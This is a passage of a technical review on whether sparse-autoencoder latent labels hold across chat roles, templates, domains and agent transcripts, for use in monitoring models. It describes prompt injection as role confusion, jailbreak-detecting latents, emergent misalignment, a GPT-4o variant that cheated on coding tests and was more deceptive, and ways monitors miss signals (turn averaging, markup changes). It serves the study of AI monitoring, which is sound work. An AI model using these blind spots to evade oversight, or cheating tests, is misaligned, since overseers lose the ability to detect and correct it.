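Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured shifts of this kind directly in the activations, without a dictionary. They wrote 150 short descriptions with no instructions and no "I" or "you", and placed each one in an assistant, a user and a system message in 25 open-weight chat models. They model the activation in role $r$ as

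$$h^{(r)} \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = \text{assistant}]\,u + \varepsilon^{(r)}$$

where $u$ is an offset that appears only in the assistant's own messages and $\varepsilon^{(r)}$ is whatever else differs. If $u$ is large, the user and system versions of a text should be closer to each other than either is to the assistant version. In 13 of the 25 models, this was true of at least 80% of held-out texts at one or more layers beyond the first third. In the other 12, the assistant version didn't stand out.

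In Qwen3.8-27B, the offset appeared at all 64 layers. It pointed in a similar direction for different texts (a mean cosine above 0.76 at every layer), a little like the constant shift in the example. The difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size from the first third of a message to the last, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. The difference made by changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the message kept only 39%. These messages had at most 65 tokens, so it isn't clear how far the offset would last into a long answer.

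Two older models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, don't have the offset, so a check of how labels behave across roles in one version of a model may not apply to the next.

Small markup details can affect activations as much as the role does. Qwen3.8-27B's template inserts an empty reasoning block into earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues omitted this block with reasoning turned off, the assistant version's activations on the message text were distinct from those of the other versions at only 9 of the 64 layers. A monitoring pipeline that rebuilds conversations with slightly different markup could therefore record different latents from those that fired when the model ran.

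The study doesn't show how many latents would cross their thresholds. The shift may be concentrated in a few directions, because changing the activations along eight directions per layer removed 74–94% of the role's effect on next-token predictions in the edited setups. If so, the latents whose encoder weights align with those directions would change most, and many others might hardly change.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, then trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from a token's activation. Because the passages are identical, the classifier can learn only from the tags' effect on activations. The paper is mainly about attacks in which outside text passes for a trusted instruction, and it finds that text written in the style of a role can produce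 activations like that role's, whatever its tag. Some web text, such as a forum post that answers a question, may therefore already produce part of the activation shift that a chat template would cause.

### Latents that only the chat model uses

Much of what chat training adds seems to sit on the template tokens themselves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained jointly on the activations of two models. They ran the same web text and chats through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent $j$ has one strength, $f_j$, computed from both models' activations, but a separate writing direction for each model:

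$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

A latent counts as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Earlier crosscoders found many of these, but Minder and colleagues show that the training penalty can create them artificially. The penalty, known as L1, is the latent's strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, and it misleads in two ways:

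- **Complete shrinkage.** If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero. The base model's share of the concept then ends up in the reconstruction error.
- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and others for the base model, at no extra cost. A shared latent with strength 3 and two directions of length 1 costs 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents of strength 3, each with one direction of length 1, also cost 3 + 3 = 6.

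To find the false cases, they calculate how well a latent's chat direction, multiplied by a single best factor $\beta$, reproduces the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models use it equally. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstruction and its error shows which artefact is responsible.

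The proposed remedy is to train with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising lengths. One shared latent then counts less toward that limit than two separate ones. In the table, a chat-only latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Model | Training | Chat-only latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
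| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 penalty | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |

The 134 chat-only latents are a tiny share of the dictionary's 73,728, but some real chat-only concepts may be missing because BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. For example, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of the two models, 1.2 in total, over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one.

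The L1 crosscoder gives more reason to doubt old labels. It contained 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same writing directions. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The two models seem to share these directions but use them on different text, so a label from the base model could be wrong for the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires elsewhere, so the 134 don't show whether chat training creates concepts or reuses them.

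### Latents that fire on template tokens

Of the 134 chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on template tokens. Many of them respond to the message that has just ended:

| What makes the latent fire | Share of its activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has refused to answer | 96.6% |
| A request for detailed information | 93.3% |
| A joke | 68.3% |
| A request to rewrite something | 58.7% |
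| A request for a summary | 49.7% |
| A question the model lacks the information to answer | 38.7% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% |

Some of these latents depend more on what the model can do than on the topic. For example, the latent for missing information fires on a question about the current price of gold but not on one about what determines the price.

Web text is a poor source of labels for latents that usually fire on chat template tokens, because those tokens don't occur there. Standard labelling could also fail on chats. If every excerpt shows the latent firing on the same end-of-turn marker, "end of the user's turn" looks like a good label even if the real trigger is a joke earlier in the message. A 32-token excerpt may also cut off most of the message. A dictionary is unlikely to learn these latents at all if its training skips template tokens because of their outlier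 activations.

Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these tokens. They took 512 conversations and replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's everywhere except on template tokens, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model's next-token probabilities match the original's and grows as they move apart. It was 0.239 over the full response and 0.507 over the first nine tokens measured. (They left out the very first token, because it comes straight after a template token and would have matched almost exactly.)

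The comparison started from the base model's activations on every token and added the crosscoder's latents back. Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over the full response and by 78% over the first nine tokens. Adding only the top half of the 3,176 latents that leaned most towards the chat model reduced it by 50% over the first nine tokens, while adding only the bottom half reduced it by 6%. Keeping the chat model's activations on only the template tokens reduced the divergence as much as adding the top half, or slightly more.

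The template tokens close about half the gap at the start of an answer, but probably less of it later. Without any chat activations, the divergence is more than three times as high on the first nine tokens as over the full response, but in the template test it is only about twice as high. That would mean the template tokens close perhaps 30% of the gap over the full response.

The test may also overstate how much chat behaviour depends on the template tokens. A base model has had little or no training on these tokens, so its activations there could be unusually bad substitutes, and restoring the chat model's activations would also undo that damage. Replacing activations on an equal number of ordinary tokens in the user's message would give a useful comparison.

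### Who is speaking

Latents can also depend on which character the model is playing. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this in the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at layers 9, 17 and 22. The model answered emotional messages as the default assistant or as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or it wrote a story. The persona setting reused two thirds of the messages from the assistant setting word for word, adding only a system prompt such as "You are X" before them.

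They recorded the latents on the five tokens between turns, on "you" in the user's message and on "I" in the model's answer. They removed latents that fired only occasionally, fired about equally in every setting, or disappeared when the prompt's framing was reworded. They then turned each remaining latent up and down and kept those with a consistent effect on the output, which left 108, 225 and 196 latents at the three layers. The table shows how many of these the settings share, excluding latents that fire most on "you". A latent counts as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half of its highest average in any setting.

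| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and personas | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Personas and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

A persona thus keeps some of the assistant's latents, while a story shares almost none of them. These counts don't show how common role-dependent latents are, because the filters were designed to remove latents that behave the same in every setting. Fewer than 1% of the latents active at these positions passed the filters.

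An "I" in a chat can activate different latents depending on whether the assistant, a persona or a fictional narrator is speaking, and the template only roughly indicates which. Danilov and colleagues found latents that separate the detached assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling. These latents sometimes activated in the default assistant when a user expressed strong emotion, and the model then answered in a theatrical style although its assigned role hadn't changed.

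Labels that describe a latent's effect on output can also depend on the turn. Four latents at layer 9 make the model step out of its persona and talk like an assistant, for example by explaining how it would play the character. In longer conversations, the effect appeared only when the researchers kept a latent turned up during at least part of a later user turn. In those conversations, turning it up only while the model was answering would make the label look wrong.

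### Treating a whole turn as one unit

Another approach is to label turns instead of tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and train a dictionary on the averages:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Averaging activations over a turn mostly cancels details that vary from token to token and keeps properties that last through the turn. If every token in the turn contains the same role offset $u$, the average contains it too. Averaging therefore wouldn't remove the kind of shift that Li and colleagues measured, and might make it easier to see.

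They trained both kinds of dictionary, each with 32,768 latents, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. They also trained a nested dictionary, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the averages and the full set must reconstruct the individual tokens. The table gives the squared error as a share of the activations' squared length.

| Dictionary trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
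|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both (nested) | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The ordinary dictionary's error more than doubles, from 0.162 on single tokens to 0.355 on turn averages. The model and conversations are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from averaging alone. Running turn averages through an existing per-token dictionary and reading its old labels is therefore a poor way to interpret them.

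Turn-averaged and per-token latents also differ in their labels. In one held-out turn, the assistant wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged latents included one labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token latents had labels about digits and arithmetic but none about the mistake. The nested dictionary's latents also reflected the mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear, so it doesn't show how often turn-averaged labels are better. The comparison also depends on how thousands of token activations are combined into a single list. Der and colleagues summed each latent's activations over the turn. Taking the maximum instead gave lists that captured a turn's general character much less reliably.

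Averaging makes monitoring less sensitive because a five-token command in a 1,000-token turn contributes only 0.5% of the average. The template tokens, where many of Gemma's chat-only latents fire, also get no more weight than any other token.

### A test with the same text in four settings

A direct test of the threshold example would put identical text in a plain document, a user turn, an assistant turn and a tool result, and compare the latents. There appears to be no published experiment that does this with SAE latents. A reasonable design would be:

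1. Choose several hundred labeled latents. For each one, collect web passages on which it fires strongly, barely fires and just fails to fire.
2. Place each passage in all four settings with exactly the same tokens. In the plain document, put neutral text of the same length as the markup in front, so that the passage starts at the same position.
3. Record each latent's input before the threshold is applied, on the passage and on the surrounding markers separately. A firing count would hide a shift from 1.0 to 1.7.
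4. Repeat the plain-document run with one word of the neutral text changed, to measure how much the inputs vary when nothing important has changed.
5. Run everything through both the base and chat models, and score the original labels in each setting.

Comparisons of activations need matching surrounding text, because Mei and Ma found that even an unrelated sentence before a prompt replaces many of its active latents. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compare five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state. They similarly put attacks and harmless texts in the same template, and conclude that detection performance can depend strongly on the template used.

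A separate threshold for each role would be enough if a latent's input shifts by about the same amount on every passage, but if the shift varies with the passage, the latent needs relabelling in that role. A shift that appears only in the chat model would suggest that fine-tuning causes it, while a shift in both models would mean that the markup itself does. The test might underestimate the effect in real conversations, because an encyclopedia passage inside an assistant turn isn't written in an assistant's style, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that style adds its own shift.

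## Do labels predict when a latent fires and what it does?

People use a label to predict which text will make the latent fire and how the model's output will change if someone turns the latent up. Few published studies test the first prediction on a new kind of text. Their results suggest that many labels stay roughly usable, although the most direct of these tests scores whole documents and leaves out rare latents. The best-known successes at the second prediction involve latents that researchers chose for their effects before reading any labels, so these successes are weak evidence about labels in general.

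### Labels from chats on other kinds of text

The most direct test is in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses latents to analyse collections of documents. A "reader" model processes each document, and every latent that fires marks the document as having the property in the latent's label. This works only if the labels are accurate on documents unlike the ones they were written from.

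Jiang and colleagues tested two dictionaries from Goodfire, an interpretability company, one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. As far as they know, both have the same size and architecture, and both were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire also used to write the labels. They took 1,000 documents from each of three sources: the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's answers to questions people had asked chatbots. They sampled 100 latents and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether each document had the property in a latent's label. They used F1 to compare these decisions with the documents on which the latent fired.

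For the 70B dictionary, the scores had a similar distribution on all three sources. The 8B scores were about as stable across sources but more spread out. GPT-5's answers are much closer to the original chats than biology abstracts are, so labels that worked only on chats should have scored clearly higher on GPT-5's answers than on the abstracts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are "fairly robust to different domains".

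But scores can be similar and still low. Jiang and colleagues plot the F1 scores without stating the medians, and they say improving the scores will probably take more fundamental changes to dictionaries than training them on a bigger model.

Most monitoring also needs labels to transfer in the opposite direction, from web text to chats. That may be harder, because chats cover many of the subjects found on web pages, such as biology, law and code, but web pages contain few instructions to an assistant. The test also changes only the text and keeps each dictionary with its own chat model.

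In a second version of the test, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for each source from ten documents on which the latent fired and ten on which it didn't. The new labels had a clearly higher median F1 for the 70B dictionary than for the 8B one on GPT-5's answers, but not on the other two sources. They discuss how the two models compare, but comparing the old and new labels on the same documents would be more useful here because it would show how much relabelling helps.

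### What the F1 scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues sampled only latents that fired in more than 10% of the documents they studied. A latent that should fire on some Pile documents but doesn't would probably drop out before anyone scored its label, so the test misses one of the main ways a label can fail.

The 10% rule is less strict than it sounds, because a single token can be enough to count a document. If a latent fires independently on one token in 1,000, the share of 1,000-token documents in which it fires at least once is

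$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Under the same assumption, a latent needs to fire on only about one token in 9,500 to appear in 10% of such documents. Real activations cluster, so the rate needed is higher. Latents for harmful requests or attempts to hide an action would rarely reach 10% of documents in any of the three sources. Some may also lack labels. The 70B dictionary has 65,536 latents but only 61,521 labels, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones.

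Common latents also make high scores easier to reach. Suppose a latent fires in a share $p$ of documents, and its label is so vague that the judge accepts it for every document. The label then has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Predicting that a latent fires in every document gives an F1 of 0.18 if it fires in 10% of them and 0.67 if it fires in half. Scoring randomly assigned labels the same way, as Paulo and colleagues did for detection, would show how much of the F1 comes from latents being common.

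Document-level scoring also hides errors about where a latent fires. In an email that asks a colleague to delete some files, a latent labeled "instructions for deleting files" might fire only on the greeting, and the document would still count as a success. This error hardly matters for searching a collection of emails, but it does for monitoring an agent to catch the moment it deletes something.

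The judge may also have ignored mistakes about who is speaking. For a related task, Jiang and colleagues told the judge to ignore any mention of an "assistant" or "user" in a label. If they did the same here, a label such as "the user is requesting a summary" could count as correct on a web page with no user, and the test would not have checked the part of the label most likely to be wrong outside a chat.

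### Searching documents by label

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is closer to how people use labels. Someone describes a property, a language model picks the latents whose labels fit, and the method ranks documents by how strongly those latents fire. The baseline uses a language model to write phrases that might appear in a matching document, then an OpenAI embedding model to find documents similar to those phrases. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching document ranks above every non-matching one.

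| Collection | Latents chosen by label | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.418 | 0.373 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 |
| The Pile | 0.443 | 0.446 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 |

The properties differ between collections, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the two methods is informative. If labels from chats worked badly on other kinds of text, the latents should do worse than the embedding search on the Pile and the abstracts. They roughly match it there, and do worst relative to it on user prompts.

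These scores depend on many latents at once, and the results were poor when the ranking relied on only the best-matching labels. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to labels that are too fine-grained and imprecise. The latents did very poorly on some properties. For questions about programming in the Pile, the top latent was labeled "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", and the latents scored 0.197, against 0.759 for the embedding search. The lack of a user in the Pile doesn't seem to explain the low score, because the latents did even worse on requests for stories among real user prompts (0.110 against 0.719), where the labels should have worked best.

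Jiang and colleagues also repeated some experiments with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the Gemma 2 2B base model, using labels from Neuronpedia. One task was to identify differences in tone between sets of chatbot answers by reading the labels of latents that fired more often in one set. The Gemma labels revealed some of the known differences, but did notably worse than the Llama labels. The Gemma experiment is closer to the move from web text to chats, but the model is also much smaller and one of the dictionaries is narrower, so the result doesn't show that the labels caused the drop. In another task, the dictionary with 16,000 latents failed to find some planted Croatian texts. None of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", so it probably had no suitable latent.

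Before reporting their own findings, Jiang and colleagues often relabelled the important latents. In a comparison of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, a latent labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" became more closely associated with role-play in the newer models. After relabelling, its label was about treating settings and objects as if they were alive. The old label wasn't absurd, but it would have suggested a different hypothesis about how the models had changed.

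A label can fail to predict when a latent fires if the same meaning is expressed differently. Karne found in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) that latents with content labels missed 7–15% of English sentences after rewording and 21–30% in Serbian, depending on the layer.

### One concept in five datasets

Averages over many labels can hide whether a single latent tracks its concept everywhere. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this for answerability, or whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They chose latents by accuracy, not by label, but the results matter for labels too, because "unanswerable questions" is a good label only if the latent recognises such questions in general.

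Heindrich and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31 of a Gemma 2 chat model. For 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they recorded each latent's value on the prompt's last token. They then fitted a slope and an intercept to predict from that value whether the question had an answer, and tested the best latents on four other datasets. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the whole activation instead of one latent.

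| Dataset | Test examples | Why a question has no answer | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain it | Best latents about 0.8, probes about 0.9 |
| IDK | 484 | The same, with short passages | A few latents match the probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes-or-no question comes with another question's passage | Latents do badly |
| Equations | 2,000 | One variable has no value | Several latents and the probe do well |
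| Celebrities | 600 | The named person is made up, so the model can't know their age | A few latents do well, the probe does badly |

The accuracy of 0.8 on SQuAD is too high to be due to chance. On 2,000 balanced examples, a latent that carries no information has an expected accuracy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.011, and the best of 131,000 such latents would reach only about 0.55. The selected latents respond to something in SQuAD, but not always to answerability in general.

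Prompt wording doesn't seem to cause the transfer failures either. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the SQuAD instructions in five ways, and neither the latents nor the probes were sensitive to the changes. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it didn't beat the best single latent.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found better latents, with over 80% accuracy, for each one. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found by searching SQuAD. The researchers suspect that dictionary training splits a complex concept across several latents, and they conclude that the usual way of searching for latents can fail even when suitable ones exist.

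The model might also have no single representation of answerability. Noticing that a passage lacks a date and failing to recognise an actor's name could be separate processes, in which case no latent could accurately have the general label. The probe's failure on celebrities is consistent with this, since the probe wasn't limited to the dictionary's directions. Training one probe on all five datasets would help to test this. If it worked on all of them, the model would have a common direction that the dictionary had missed or split up.

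Probes weren't clearly better than latents outside SQuAD. Their accuracy there varied widely between training samples, and choosing latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made the results much more erratic. Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem for labels, because a latent can be right about 80% of the time on one set of unanswerable questions and nearly useless on another.

### A dictionary from pretraining, used on GPT-4o

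*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the best-known success in moving a dictionary from pretraining text to a chat model. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

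They trained a TopK dictionary with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after further fine-tuning, and selected latents as follows:

1. They ran 44 test questions through the original chat model and nine misaligned versions of it. For each latent, they calculated how much its average activation had risen and kept the 1,000 with the largest rises. Each latent's number is its rank in this list.
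2. They turned up each of the 1,000 latents in the original model by adding its writing direction to the activations at every token. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, and ended up with the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

They interpreted the ten latents only after this, with help from OpenAI's o3 model. They looked at the strongest examples in WebText, an open collection of web pages, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

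| Latent | Strongest web examples | Strongest chat examples |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreaks and offensive passages |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Sarcastic prompts, or answers that follow instructions to be sarcastic |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Instructions to write sarcastically, and the answers |
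| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts and role-play |

The columns match well for the three sarcasm latents, and a label written from the web examples would probably have been a useful guide to the chats. Such a label would have been less useful for latent #10. In one of its top web examples, captured German airmen from the Second World War joke about their attacks. In a top chat example, a user sets up a career counsellor character who ignores ethics and the law. The label "Quotes from morally questionable characters" is related to both, but someone searching the labels for "jailbreak" wouldn't find this latent.

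Wang and colleagues named the latent "toxic persona" after looking at web text, chat examples, the jailbreaks that activate it, its vocabulary projection (with tokens such as "killing" and "executions") and the output of a steered model. The study therefore shows that a latent from a base model can keep a recognisable meaning in a chat model, but it doesn't test whether a label written only from web text would have been enough.

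These latents could also be hard to label from short excerpts. Many of them stay active over long stretches of a document, and they often fire most strongly on tokens with no obvious connection to the concept.

### What turning the latents up and down did

When Wang and colleagues turned up latent #10, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When asked what religion it would design, it described one based on controlling other people. Turning the latent down in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Turning the other nine latents up or down had the same effects.

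The effects were quite specific. Latent #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire latent did cause factual errors. "Sarcasm in fiction" had the strongest effect on how often the model gave absurd answers. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated this latent more, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

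For others among the ten latents that most strongly control misalignment, the label gives little idea of the effect. Wang and colleagues describe #573 as first-person narrative, #401 as miscellaneous fiction and narration, and #274 as conflict in fiction.

Steering also differs from the latent's normal activity because it adds the same vector at every token, including tokens where the latent would be inactive, at strengths up to 0.75 of the typical length of an activation. This shows what the writing direction can do, but the latent's ordinary activations may be too weak or too rare to have the same effect. Removing only the latent's contribution, on the tokens where it fires, would be a closer test of its role in the misaligned models.

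### Detecting misaligned models and jailbreaks

In the main set of fine-tuned models, the rise in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. For the top latents, one test question was usually enough to tell the two groups apart, although questions designed to bring out misalignment worked better than ordinary ones. Nine of the misaligned models had also been used to rank the latents, so this was not a fully independent test.

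The results from mixed training data are more impressive. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers began to appear when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Latent #10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That version scored zero on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. These results are behind proposals to use the latent as an early warning signal.

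Some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned answers even though latent #10 activated fairly weakly. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, because the same models were often incoherent and harmless training data had nearly the same effect as harmful data. They are probably right, but weak activation still doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are harmless.

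In one experiment, Wang and colleagues interpreted latent #10 from its top chat examples and used that interpretation to predict where it would fire. They expected it to respond most to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. They tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, using o3-mini to identify the jailbreaks that involved such a character. The latent's peak activation distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Because the prediction came from reading chats, its success supports relabelling latents on chats more than trusting labels from web text.

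### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

These results are good evidence about the ten latents but very weak evidence about the other 2.1 million, because a search for the ten most useful latents could succeed at almost any overall rate of accurate labels. If only 1% of the labels in the dictionary were accurate on chats, there would still be 21,000 accurate ones, and the search could easily find ten of them.

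Wang and colleagues say the problem was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that brought it out. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. They suggest that longer post-training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

They also checked whether the search could start without the test questions, by ranking latents on examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to spot the important latents in such a list from their labels or top examples. The label "toxic speech" would probably attract attention, but "sarcasm in fiction" might not, and "first-person narrative" almost certainly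 wouldn't.

Steering studies that selected their latents less strictly give more reason for caution. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each latent in two ways, using the top tokens in its vocabulary projection. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone turns the latent up. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that output-side labels generally predict a latent's effect better than input-side ones.

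Researchers may be able to screen latents before running any interventions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly each latent must be turned up to produce a fixed effect, using only how close its writing direction lies to those of other latents. The strongest rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.546, so this closeness accounts for at most about 30% of the variation in rank. For Qwen3-8B, closeness helped predict whether a latent could steer the model at all, but not how strongly the latents that could steer it had to be turned up. The relationship also weakened in deep layers, where steering often needed more strength than the experiment allowed.

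## Reading latents on agent and tool-use transcripts

Most tests of labels use documents, short questions or chats, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often labels from web text are right on agent transcripts. The little direct evidence consists mainly of one academic study with its own labels, written from an agent's games, some work on the decision to call a tool, and case studies in the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic publishes with its models.

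### What is different about an agent transcript

The tool descriptions near the start of a transcript, called schemas, cover actions that the agent may never take, so a latent for deleting files can fire in a session where the agent deletes nothing. Tool calls are often written in JSON, and a destructive call may contain only a command and a file path, without the explanation that would surround them on a web page. Tool results add text from outside sources, such as emails and web pages, next to the agent's own words.

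The format also influences what the agent does. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the start of a tool call to the wording of the request, the content of the task, the tool definitions and the template for making calls. Its transcoder analysis finds that some features are sensitive to the request and others are structural. A latent that is active just before a call may therefore reflect the format more than the agent's goal.

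Agent transcripts can also be much longer than the contexts used to train some dictionaries. Runs in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attempt AI research, last 12 to 24 hours, and one game in the academic study takes about 50,000 tokens. Developers trained several public dictionaries on contexts of only about 1,000 tokens. Running a whole transcript through the model produces activations at positions absent from such a dictionary's training data. Cutting the transcript into short windows avoids this but removes context. If an agent breaks a promise it made 20,000 tokens earlier, the window containing the breach won't include the promise, so nothing in that window shows a betrayal.

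Agents also repeat themselves when they check the same tool many times or retry failed calls. Log files can add more repetition, and *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agent logs, has to remove duplicate records from exports that accumulate over a session. Suppose a log stores the whole conversation again at each of 50 model calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens. The file then holds 1,275,000 tokens for a 50,000-token conversation, including 50 copies of the opening and one of the ending. A latent that fires on the tool schemas in the opening would look 50 times as common as one that fires on the final action. Duplicates can also distort relabelling, since a latent's 40 strongest excerpts could be 40 copies of one error message, and the resulting label would look misleadingly precise.

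### A latent labelled "phishing"

Suppose an agent manages someone's inbox, and a latent labelled "phishing" fires at three points in the transcript.

| Text on which the latent fires | Part of the transcript | Peak strength |
|---|---|---|
| An email that threatens to close the mailbox unless the reader confirms a password | Tool result | 9 |
| A plan to report that email to the security team | Agent's reasoning | 7 |
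| A message asking a colleague for a password | Agent's call to the email tool | 8 |

The label is accurate in all three places, and it would do well in a detection test. But the email shows only that somebody targeted the user, the plan to report it is good behaviour, and the message to the colleague may be an attack. Someone who records only the latent's highest value in each transcript would record 9 here, which comes from the email, and would also record 9 if the agent had reported the email and then stopped.

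Knowing who wrote each token helps. If we count only the agent's own tokens, the value is 8 for the agent that wrote to the colleague and 7 for the agent that only reported the email, a gap too small to rely on. If we count only tokens inside outgoing calls, the attack still scores 8, and the harmless agent scores zero unless it attaches the suspicious email to its report. The agent's call then contains the outsider's text, and we need the tool's name and the recipient's address to tell the report from the attack. Finding the agent's tokens can also take some care, because some chat templates put tool results inside a user turn, and a simple filter by turn would mix the user's words with a stranger's.

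The positions where a latent fires show the order of events. If the latent did not fire until the email arrived, the agent's later text could be a reaction to the email. If it fired on a draft before any such email arrived, the idea came from somewhere else, perhaps from a user who asked for a security training exercise. That request might be 30,000 tokens earlier, and a reader who hasn't seen it can't tell whether the message to the colleague is an attack.

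A latent can also fire on the message without helping to produce it. Liu and colleagues found that most of the latents they studied fire on one kind of text and promote another.

### Labels from an agent's Diplomacy games

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed academic test in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied how a large Qwen3 model changed as they trained it with reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The model played by calling tools that showed the board, sent messages, submitted orders, kept a diary and ended each phase of the game. Most of the analysis covers 900 games from one successful run of 25 training steps.

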